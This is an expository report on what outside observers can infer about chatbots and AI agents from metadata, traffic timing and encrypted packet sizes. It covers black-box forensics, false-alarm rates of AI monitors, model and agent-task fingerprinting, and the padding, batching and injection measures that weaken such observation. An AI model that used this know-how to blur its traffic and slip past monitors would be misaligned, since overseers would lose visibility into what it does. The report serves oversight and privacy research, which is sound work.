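# What outside data reveal about the state of software-only AI systems

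## What can be seen from outside a software-only AI system

A software-only AI system acts only through computers and networks, with no robot body or sensors of its own. Examples include chatbots and most agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and software tools carry them out. Many of the people who have to judge such a system do not run it. They include the network staff of a company whose employees use it, customers who pay for its answers, accident investigators and regulators. They cannot inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers), its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or the operator's private logs. They have to rely on outside data, which is anything observable without access to these. Much of it is metadata, which describes a communication, such as who sent it, when, how much data was sent and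 by which protocol, but does not include its content.

Outside data are worth collecting to the extent that they reveal the system's state, meaning what the system is doing or how its operator has configured it at a given time. Questions about state include which model is running, what task it is performing and whether it works as intended, and outside data answer some of these much better than others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. Connection counts and response times are mostly evidence about service, since a server can return wrong answers promptly.

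### The recorder a robot can carry

Robots give an investigator more evidence than software-only systems do. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. The ethical black box, a device or a software module, stores time-stamped records of the robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot disturb the robot. The draft suggests recording motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, camera frames perhaps every 10 seconds, and user commands whenever they occur. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as the last 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation*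 (2020), an earlier paper on the same proposal.

Much of the value of such a record comes from cross-checking its entries. The draft has one field for a motor's commanded position and another for its actual position, so a gap between them points to a fault or an obstruction. In the sample record, for a small wheeled robot, the decision field reads "obstacle detected". An investigator can check that reason against the infrared readings stored beside it, which are consistent with an obstacle. Six of the eight sensors read 0.05, while the other two read higher, at 0.23 and 0.15.

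Without the fields that require a body, little of substance remains. The remaining fields are text commands, text replies, the state of the wireless connection, and a decision code with its reason. The code and reason come from inside the system. An outsider can therefore observe a software-only system's messages, connections and use of resources such as electricity, but has no sensor readings to check them against.

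In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield recalled that he and Marina Jirotka had argued that "all robots (and AIs)" should carry a recorder, which would extend the proposal to software. Designs for agents have since appeared. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one that logs the action a model proposed, the verdicts of the guardrails that evaluated it, any human approval and the exact command that ran. It leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes another recorder, which is meant to establish what crossed the network and where it went. Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that an international standard on AI system logging had reached its final draft by June 2026. All of this depends on the operator installing the recorder and handing over the record.

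### Five places to observe from

Without that cooperation, what observers can measure depends on where they observe from. Four measurements recur: connection count (how many network connections a system has open at a moment, or opens in a period), data type (the kind of content a connection carries, such as text, images, code or model weights), message size and response time. The meaning of each measurement also depends on where it is taken. In the table, an API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model and receive its answers, a workstation is a user's computer, and a token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that a language model produces one at a time.

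| Place | Connection count | Data type | Message size | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network path | Connections between pairs of addresses | Inferred from direction and volume when encryption hides the content | Bytes per packet and per connection | Gap between the end of an upload and the start of the reply |
| Workstation | Connections that each program opens | As on the network path, plus the files a program reads and writes | Bytes that each program sends and receives | Time from a program's request to its reply |
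| API | The observer's own requests only | Known exactly | Characters or tokens in the answer | Time to the first token and to the last |
| Data-centre boundary | All users' traffic added together | Inferred from volume and destination | Total bytes in and out | Measurable only if the observer can match requests with replies |
| Public records | Rarely published | Examples that users post | Rarely published | Complaints of slowness, notices of outages |

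Encryption normally hides the content of traffic from an observer on the network path, although *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) cites earlier work that deduced model outputs from sequences of packet sizes. The observer can see network addresses but has to guess what software is behind them.

An observer with access to a workstation can link network traffic to the program that produced it. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, notes that running a program and changing files can also leave traces in the operating system that survive when other evidence is missing. Behavioural twins remain hard to distinguish even with this access. These are two programs that behave alike and differ only in which software or remote service is involved. The method also covers only computers the observer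 manages. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that they did not know who in an organisation was using which AI system, including on personal devices.

An observer using the API can passively record signals the system gives off anyway, and can also probe it by sending chosen inputs and analysing the answers. The answers come with a label that names the model, but the label is weak evidence of which model produced them. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a tool for auditing agents in which every test run logs both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, because a name may not correspond to a stable underlying model. A provider could still change the model without changing either name.

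An observer at the boundary of a data centre sees a large volume of traffic but in less detail, because requests from thousands of users arrive mixed together. The observer can also compare traffic with electricity use. Hardware leaves records too, and Staeves and colleagues list contracts, payments and usage logs among the traces of training a model on rented machines. The machines' owner or the bank holds those documents, so an investigator may be able to get them without the AI developer's help.

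Public records are the easiest source to obtain and the most uneven. Users describe changes in a system's behaviour on review sites and social media, and several organisations, including the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, maintain databases of AI incidents. Rao and colleagues report complaints that each database applies its own criteria and that inclusion depends heavily on news coverage. Finding no record of an incident is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

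### Three levels of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigators by what they can access. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. Grey-box access does not include those, but it does include the deployment's logs, the prompts in force, the documents the system retrieves from and the record of the tools an agent called. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs, timing and other externally observable behaviour, and an investigator needs the provider's cooperation for anything more.

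They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted stored document, a malicious instruction hidden in the input, a model update or a weakness in the checks on the assistant's tools. The firm, with grey-box access, can correlate logs and prompts and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can test whether the training data were at fault. A regulator with black-box access has only the harmful outputs, so it must reason from the system's behaviour or from a substitute model built to imitate it, and its conclusion will be the least certain of the three.

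Dehghantanha and Homayoun call these levels idealised because real access is often fragmentary and may consist of logs without prompts or weights without training data. Their scheme also does not include the network observer, who usually has less than black-box access. Someone recording encrypted traffic can see the size and timing of the inputs and outputs but cannot read them.

### What the four measurements count

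A connection count depends on the rule used for counting. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) sets out the internet standard for reporting such data. Its unit is the flow, a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that identify a program's end of the conversation) and the transport protocol. One connection makes two flows under this definition, because the source and destination are reversed in packets going the other way. A flow record also holds measured quantities such as the total number of bytes.

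The number of connections also depends on how a person reaches the AI system. In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) captured nearly 10,000 sessions with models from three providers over wired, Wi-Fi and 5G links. Requests through an API used a single connection to the provider, while the same prompt typed into a browser produced several connections at once, with extra exchanges. Several simultaneous connections may therefore come from several users or from one person with one browser tab.

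The same recordings show that an observer can, to some extent, infer the type of data without reading it. When a user asks for a picture, a small upload precedes a large download. When a user asks a question about a picture, a large upload precedes a short text reply. Exchanges of text alone move far less data than either. A coding agent given one human instruction produced a long series of exchanges, and apart from one large file download, its replies arrived at about a hundredth of the data rate of the other cases. Industry reports put the average split of AI traffic at 74% download and 26% upload, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the download share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the type of content and the phase of the session. These are tendencies in traffic from known services, and a program that compressed, padded or bundled its messages would make them harder to detect.

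Message size is a similarly indirect measure. An observer records bytes but wants to know the length of the answer in tokens, and providers do not disclose how they pack tokens into packets.

Response time can mean the wait until an answer begins or the wait until it ends. To measure the first, Nguyen and colleagues divided a session into the handshake that sets up the encrypted connection, the prompt, a processing stage with almost no traffic, and the response. Many responses opened with a 24-byte control packet that arrived before any real content, so the researchers ignored packets below 50 bytes. An observer who counted the control packets would report a shorter wait for the same system.

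### Why one number is ambiguous

Suppose the counting rule is settled and the count is correct. It is still the product of two quantities that the observer may not know separately. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives the relation as L = λW: the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If every request opens one connection and closes it when the answer is complete, then

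open connections = requests per second × mean duration in seconds.

To prove Little's law, suppose the system is empty at time 0 and at time T, and N requests arrive in between. Let A be the total time those requests spend inside. The average number inside is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average stay is A/N. Since A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), the law follows. Requests don't have to arrive at a steady rate or be served in a particular order, and Little extends the law to periods that begin or end with requests still in progress.

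A service that receives 50 requests a second and takes 12 seconds to answer each has 600 connections open on average. If an observer later counts 1,200, requests may have doubled to 100 a second, or they may have stayed at 50 while answers now take 24 seconds, because the operator has switched to a slower model, users are setting harder tasks or a machine has failed. The count alone is not enough to tell which. An observer who also measures the arrival rate can calculate the duration, since any two of the three quantities give the third, but still can't tell why answers take longer.

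On a language-model server the two factors also move together. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) treats the duration of a request as a fixed time, C₁, plus an added time, C₂, for each request the server is handling at once. Combined with Little's law, this gives an average duration of W = C₁ / (1 − λC₂), as long as the server is not close to saturation. If C₁ is 6 seconds and C₂ is 0.01 seconds, values chosen here to fit the example, 50 requests a second give a duration of 12 seconds and 600 connections, as before. About 67 requests a second give 18 seconds and 1,200 connections. A one-third rise in demand therefore doubles the number of connections, with no change in the model, the machines or the kind of task.

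An experiment in *Late but Valuable* (2026) shows the same effect on response times. One graphics processor ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, first with 8 simultaneous requests and then with 56. When the model reasoned at length before replying, answers took 39.4 seconds on average with 8 requests and 87.4 seconds with 56. The answers were only slightly longer under the heavier load, but the server generated each one at roughly half the speed. A customer timing the replies could easily have suspected a different model, although other people's requests caused the slowdown.

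Even all three quantities in Little's law do not fully reveal a system's state, because they are averages over everything in the system. Suppose 45 of the 50 requests each second are short questions that take 4 seconds, and 5 are agent tasks that take 84 seconds. The questions account for 180 open connections and the tasks for 420. The total is 600 and the mean duration is 12 seconds, the same as if every request took 12 seconds. An operator can split the figures by type of request, and Little's law then holds for each type separately. An outside observer can do this only with another signal that differs between the types, such as message size. Some internal states produce identical outside data in every respect, so no combination of signals can distinguish them.

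Operators use the law with more success. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) uses it to estimate how many requests a server is handling, and its estimates of how long a request stays were within 5.5% of the measured values on average. The calculation relies on knowing the model and the hardware, which outsiders usually don't know.

### Baselines and alarms

An observer judges new data by comparing them with a baseline, a record of normal operation. For example, a count of 1,200 is a warning only if the normal count is lower, such as 600. Computer security has depended on baselines for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes detectors that flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine from detectors that look for behaviour listed in advance as undesirable. The first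 kind needs a well-founded account of what is usual.

A baseline of normal behavior is hard to establish for AI services. The queueing study *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) cites a 213-day record of requests to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which the pattern of arrivals changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. Requests also came in stronger bursts than on an ordinary Microsoft cloud service with the same average rate. A threshold set in a calm window would raise alarms throughout a bursty one. Providers also change their models without notice, so last month's baseline may describe a different system. Practitioners at the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

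Even with a good baseline, rare conditions are still a problem. The quality of an alarm is measured by recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that are right. Some studies of AI monitors, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate instead of recall, which is 1 minus recall. Recall describes how the detector performs on abnormal cases, whereas precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among everything the observer examines.

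Let 1 session in 10,000 be abnormal. A detector has 99% recall and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal sessions, which sounds excellent. Over a million sessions it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, so precision is just under 1%. Axelsson uses Bayes' theorem to derive the same figure for a medical test with these error rates, and notes that it often surprises people. Even if the detector caught all 100 abnormal sessions, its precision would still be about 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

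Axelsson considered a small computer installation that produced a million log entries a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught all of the intruders' entries and raised one false alarm per 100,000 entries, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of them, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% would be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach so low a false-alarm rate while keeping useful recall, and expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms.

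Published tests of AI monitors can hide this difficulty. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmark designers set the share of bad cases far above any rate found in deployment, so scores that include precision are a poor guide to real use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors meant to predict misbehaviour, tries to correct for this by reporting precision at a base rate of 8%. None of the models it evaluated met both of its conditions, a recall of at least 75% and a precision of at least 70%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that only just met them would be right in roughly one alarm out of 370.

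Such a detector is useful as a filter. In the worked example, an alarm raises the chance that a session is abnormal from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the number of sessions to inspect more closely falls from a million to ten thousand. Applying a second test of the same quality to those sessions would raise precision to about 50% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. Errors in outside signals are seldom independent. For example, a busy server both slows responses and increases the number of open connections, so alarms on the two signals may both be false for the same reason.

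## What encrypted traffic reveals about chatbots and AI agents

An observer on the network path, such as an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network, can record the size, timing and direction of encrypted messages. Since 2024, researchers have used these recordings to infer the topic of a conversation, which model produced the answers, and what task a team of agents was working on. Most of them present this as an attack on users' privacy, but the same inferences also give outsiders evidence about the state of an AI system.

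### Why size and timing remain visible

Users dislike waiting for a complete answer, so most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, encrypts each message separately and leaves its length almost unchanged. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

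encrypted size = original size + a constant.

The ciphers common in TLS today do not hide small differences in length, unlike ciphers that process data in fixed blocks of, for example, 16 bytes.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that DeepSeek's web chatbot added 102 bytes to each token. DeepSeek's model splits the word "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so the chatbot would send it as two messages of 107 and 109 bytes. OpenAI's GPT splits the same word into "se", "ver" and "ability", which would take three messages. Message sizes therefore depend on both the text and the model that produced it.

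The gaps between messages carry information too, because each token takes time to compute. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Predictable text passes the check in longer runs, so it arrives in larger bursts than text that is hard to predict.

An observer can exploit these patterns without understanding them by sending many questions to the service, recording the sizes and gaps of the replies, labeling each recording and training a classifier on them. The classifier can then label recordings of other people's traffic. Its labels are only probable because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, different conversations can leave identical traces. "Paris" and "Tokyo" are both five letters long, so a right answer and a wrong one may look the same on the network. None of the studies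 described here tried to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The first attacks tried to recover the text itself. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky reconstructed answers from the lengths of their tokens. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, quoted success rates under ideal conditions of 29% for reconstructing a response and 55% for inferring its topic; *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites 27% and 53%. An attacker also cannot check which reconstructions are right. Also in 2024, Carlini and Nasr used the timing effects of speculative decoding to infer properties of prompts, and another group estimated the number of tokens in an answer from the total time it took. That number can reveal the language of a translation.

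### Recognising one question among thousands

McDonald and Bar Or asked a more modest question, whether an observer could tell that a conversation was about one particular subject. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 phrasings of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They used 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora as background. They tested 28 models from the major providers, asking each phrasing 100 times and each background question once, which gave up to 21,716 recordings per model. They also inserted extra spaces at random to make providers less likely to reuse stored results.

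They then trained three kinds of classifier: LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences; and BERT, a pretrained language model that they adapted by turning sizes and gaps into special tokens. They tested each classifier on 20 phrasings that were not in its training data and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 46%, which is the share of money-laundering questions in the data.

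With the best classifier for each model, 13 of the 28 scored 98.0% or higher. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but in their results table, 17 models exceeded 97%. Google's Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%, and Amazon's Nova Lite scored lowest, at 71.2%.

For the most exposed models, message sizes revealed more than timing did. For Mistral Large, an LSTM scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone. Timing mattered more where the provider sent tokens in large groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, and LightGBM scored 83.4% from its timing and 78.5% from its sizes. In a separate test on GPT-4o, changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, made no significant difference. In a larger collection of 121,111 recordings, all three classifiers improved with more training data.

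These scores are impressive, but the test was narrow. Most of the 100 phrasings ask whether money laundering is illegal, and the answers are presumably as alike as the questions. The experiment shows that an observer can recognise the answer to a known question, even when the question is worded in a new way. McDonald and Bar Or left it to later work to test whether an observer can recognise a whole topic, which contains many questions with very different answers. They also did not test conversations of several turns, which might contain more clues.

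### What the projection to rare conversations assumes

Nearly half of the recordings in the experiment concerned money laundering. On a real network hardly any would, and the base rate would pull precision down. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation. If r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

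precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f).

Projected precision was 100% for 17 models when the classifier caught between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. When it caught 50%, projected precision stayed at 100% for eight of those models and fell to between 0.2% and 10.5% for the other nine.

The formula explains the jump. If a classifier raises no false alarms in the test, f is zero and the projected precision is 100%, however low the recall. A single false alarm in 2,343 background questions lowers the precision to 10.5% at 50% recall, exactly the figure for four of the nine models. The test set probably contained about 2,343 background questions, since that is a fifth of 11,716.

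A sample this small cannot establish a false-alarm rate close to zero. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 2,343 questions, that is roughly 1 in 780, which would make precision 1.5% at 20% recall. The test is therefore compatible with any precision from 1.5% to 100%. Showing that even half of the alarms would be right at that recall would require about 150,000 background questions without one false alarm.

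The projection also assumes that real background traffic looks like questions from Quora. People on a real network also ask about tax evasion or banking rules, and the answers may resemble those on the target topic more closely than anything in the sample does. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading. Microsoft, where both work, said on its security blog that nearly every flagged conversation would be about the sensitive topic, and added that the volume and diversity of the data limit such estimates. Given the size of the sample, those limits deserve more weight than the estimate itself.

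Even at a precision of 1.5%, the method would be useful as a first filter. But a classifier set to a recall of 20% misses four out of five target conversations, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a conversation isn't a target.

### Identifying the model

Timing can also help customers find out which model a service is running. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) imagined a reseller that advertises its own advanced model but secretly forwards every prompt to a well-known provider. They wanted the customer to be able to discover this from the traffic alone, without sending test questions.

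The researchers first had six small models repeat identical text on the same graphics processor, and each model produced its own pattern of gaps between tokens. They then trained a neural network on 36 features of packet size and timing, calculated over half-second windows. The tests covered 16 small open models and 10 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. For the commercial models, they trained the network on one day's traffic and tested it on traffic from another day, from another location, and through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the traffic again and routes it through another country. They report that accuracy stayed high under different network conditions.

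Alhazbi and colleagues regard the rhythm as an inherent characteristic of the model, but they also say that it depends on the hardware. If the rhythm changes, the provider may have replaced the model or moved the same model to different machines. The server may also be busier, which slows token generation, as in the experiment with Qwen3-8B described earlier. The method is therefore better suited to recognising a service that is running as it did during training than to explaining why a service has changed.

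The largest test so far dates from September 2026. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, put 60 prompts to each of 10 models in 100 separate sessions, which makes 60,000 interactions. The prompts belonged to six categories: summarisation, code generation, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. The researchers also recorded teams of agents at work on ten kinds of task. Their abstract and their results section disagree on every main result:

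| Inference | Accuracy from guessing | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models | 10% | 97.7% | 95.67% |
| Which of 6 prompt categories | 16.67% | 76.7% | 67.37% |
| Which of 10 agent tasks | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0%, for two ways of organising the team |
| Number of agent runs | | 2,838 | 3,970 |

The abstract may describe an earlier version of the data. The discussion below uses the figures in the results section, which are safer because the paper describes in detail the tests that produced them. *Detecting Shadow AI* already cites the higher figure for models.

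To identify the model, the researchers calculated 168 statistics for each recording and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They always tested it on prompts absent from the training data. The statistics fall into six families. One of them describes bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in the same direction. The researchers trained the classifier on each family alone and then on everything except that family:

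| Family | Number of statistics | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.17% | 86.33% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.83% | 95.83% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.50% | 95.67% |
| Order of packets | 22 | 48.00% | 95.83% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.83% | 97.33% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.17% | 96.33% |

Bursts were nearly as informative as all 168 statistics together, and they were the only family whose removal made classification worse. The total volume of data was the least useful, although it is the easiest for an observer to measure. A second analysis that did not depend on any one classifier produced the same ranking. Telling ten equally likely models apart requires log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information, and the number of bytes in the bursts provided 3.02 bits.

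Some of this information may have little to do with how a model generates text. The size of the smallest burst hardly varied within a model, yet it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this size could depend on how the serving software ends a stream or on the extra data it attaches to messages. If so, a software update could change the fingerprint while the model stayed the same. They therefore call the result a fingerprint of the deployed system, which includes the model, its later training and the software around it. The classifier almost always told apart two models built on the same Qwen3-14B base, while its most common mistake was to confuse a Phi model with a Llama model.

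### Identifying the kind of question and the agents' task

The category of a prompt was harder to infer than the model. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model on 48 of the prompts and tested it on the other 12. Using only the length of the request, the classifiers were 51.68% accurate, mainly because a request for a summary contains the text to summarise. A user can easily change that length, so the researchers then used only the response. This gave an accuracy of 67.37%, slightly better than the 65.10% from all traffic. The classifiers most often confused code generation and mathematics, whose answers have similar timing. Each category had only ten prompts, so the result may depend on which ones the researchers chose.

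Teams of agents leave more to observe because they call a model many times during a task. The ten kinds of task included bargaining, repairing software, analysing contracts and clinical reasoning. Each team had two to five agents. In some runs a central planner coordinated them, and in others they could all contact one another directly. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model but not the traffic among the agents. With all 247 statistics, the classifier named the right kind of task in about 86% of cases. Without the statistics based on packet size or volume, it could still use the sequence of calls, pauses and bursts. Its accuracy was then 54.0% for teams without a planner and 58.7% for teams with one.

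An observer who saw the traffic of only one agent still identified the task in 66.5% of runs without a planner and 78.0% of runs with one. When the observer saw the traffic of up to four agents, accuracy rose to 84.3% without a planner and 85.9% with one. Network staff at a company who can't monitor some of the machines its agents run on could therefore still learn roughly what the team of agents is doing from the rest of the traffic.

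Agents that use tools leave even clearer patterns. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* shows examples from ChatGPT. A web search produces one burst of traffic while the agent retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. An agent that draws diagrams sends a text description, calls an outside service, then pauses for a long time before making a few final requests. Plain conversation produces a fairly even flow. The paper's AgentPrint system divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction per slice. It distinguished five types of behaviour, such as generating an image and analysing a document. The paper reports its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, as 0.889 in the detailed evaluation but 0.924 in the main text.

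### The closed-world problem

The September 2026 benchmark measured accuracy only in closed-world tests, in which every example belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. The classifier has to choose one of ten models, so it would mislabel an eleventh model as one of those ten. The tests also assume that the observer knows exactly where each interaction begins and ends. An observer on an office network has neither a complete list of the models in use nor a marker at the start of each conversation.

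Some of the benchmark's own results indicate how much this matters. As the number of candidate models rose from 5 to 20, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. The accuracy of a simpler classifier, which used 35 statistics, fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. Changing the traffic after training lowered accuracy more. Adding instructions before and after each prompt, without changing its meaning, cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. For agents, a classifier trained on teams with a planner and tested on teams without one, or the reverse, was right in 52.0% of runs, compared with 83.0% when the organisation stayed the same. All of these results are far better than guessing, and an observer who noticed that the conditions had changed and retrained the classifier on the new ones might recover much of the loss.

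The conditions were also simpler than in the cloud services the paper's title refers to, because the researchers downloaded the ten models and ran them on their own server. All the agents used one small Llama model, and the researchers recorded the agents' traffic inside the machine. The recordings therefore do not show how a commercial provider groups or pads its messages, or how its traffic changes when thousands of other customers share its hardware. The benchmark is good evidence that models and tasks leave different traces, but much weaker evidence that an observer could achieve the same accuracy against ChatGPT or Claude.

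AgentPrint comes closer to real use because its traffic came from a live service. Its targets were 50 of the most popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users choose from a store. From the main connection alone, it identified the right GPT with an F1 score of 0.824 in a closed-world test and 0.812 in an open-world test, which also included agents outside the 50. The scores rose to 0.866 and 0.848 when the observer could also see the browser's connections to other websites. Adding unknown agents appears to have lowered the scores only slightly.

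However, unlisted agents accounted for only 428 of the test's 7,739 recordings, or less than 6%. In the store, about a third of visits to the 500 most popular agents went to those outside the top 50, and there are thousands more agents beyond the top 500. The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out each agent's special functions, excluded agents that behaved like the basic chatbot, and discarded text-only replies of fewer than 500 characters. Ordinary use includes many short, generic exchanges. AgentPrint had the most trouble with agents that replied in plain text, often confusing them with one another, so more such traffic would probably lower its scores.

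Researchers have studied this problem for longer with websites. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) covers attacks on Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to conceal which sites a person visits. The best classifiers achieved both high precision and high recall against real background traffic, so the method can work in an open world. Performance fell sharply when the training data came from one network and the test data from another, and it recovered when the researchers trained and tested on a mixture of both. An observer of AI traffic would probably also need training data from the network in question. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, this approach requires a capture point on the network and a trained classifier for every agent and provider, and it gives only probable answers.

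### Padding, batching and injected packets

A provider can reduce the leak by changing how it sends answers. Padding adds meaningless data so that a message's size no longer reveals the length of the token. Batching holds back several tokens and sends them together, which hides their individual lengths and leaves fewer gaps between packets to measure. Injection mixes fake packets with real ones to disguise both size and timing. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would give the strongest protection, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and delays the answer.

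McDonald and Bar Or tested all three milder measures on GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect. Random padding lowered the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%, batches of five tokens lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and injection lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Injection also doubled or tripled traffic, and its effect varied by model. It reduced the score based on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 Mini but had no useful effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent more than four tokens at a time and were still among the 17 with a projected precision of 100%.

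A drop of four or five points can matter more than it appears to. Before any fix, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's Azure service in the main experiment, close to its score in the later test with padding. Yet at a setting that caught 10% of the target conversations, only a projected 2.3% of the conversations it flagged would be real targets. An attack with a high average score can still raise too many false alarms when targets are rare, which helps explain why Microsoft could describe the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical. That judgement applies to current methods, and McDonald and Bar Or expect attackers to improve.

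Cloudflare had already adopted random padding in response to the 2024 attack. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral adds a similar field. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the Whisper Leak results predate these changes, so they describe how exposed the services were in 2025 and are not current measurements.

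A provider's protections do not always cover the whole path to the user. Zhang and colleagues found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots combined padding with batching, so an observer saw only large packets of several thousand bytes. The same companies' APIs usually put about two tokens in a packet. Zhang and colleagues knew of no API provider other than Cloudflare that padded its messages, although OpenAI had introduced its random field two months before their paper appeared. Other companies have built many chatbots on these APIs. Even when an API protects its messages, the chatbot company's server unpacks them and often sends the text to the user's browser one token at a time, so an observer near the user can see the length of each token.

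To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time:

| Service | Protection | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
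| Chatbot built on a GPT API | Batching, but only as far as the chatbot's server | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on an open model | Padding, but only as far as the chatbot's server | 91.6% | 89.6% |

These results are also closed-world, with prompts in a standard format, and the researchers set up the system in the last row themselves. The comparison between rows is more informative than the individual figures. Batching made GPT-4o's API noticeably harder to classify, but putting an ordinary chatbot in front of it undid most of the benefit.

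Microsoft suggests that users turn off streaming where the service allows it, which leaves an observer with little more than the total length of the answer and the time it took. It also recommends a VPN, which hides the provider's address from the local network, but tests by Alhazbi and colleagues suggest that an observer can still detect the timing pattern of the tokens.

Padding individual tokens does little to hide what an agent does between them. A search still takes time, and a generated image is still a large file. AgentPrint relied on such coarse patterns and assumed that providers already batched and padded tokens. The same defences affect both eavesdroppers and outsiders with a legitimate reason to watch, such as a company checking which AI services its staff use. As these defences spread, the topic of a conversation should become harder to infer from network traffic than the broad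 type of activity.

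## Finding AI agents on office computers by their processes and connections

A company that watches its own network can tell that someone in the building is using a language model, and sometimes which one, but not which program sent the request. It also can't observe laptops that employees take home or models that run entirely on one machine. Software on the workstation can fill some of these gaps, because the operating system keeps track of which program owns each connection. In *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis tested how much this helps on Windows.

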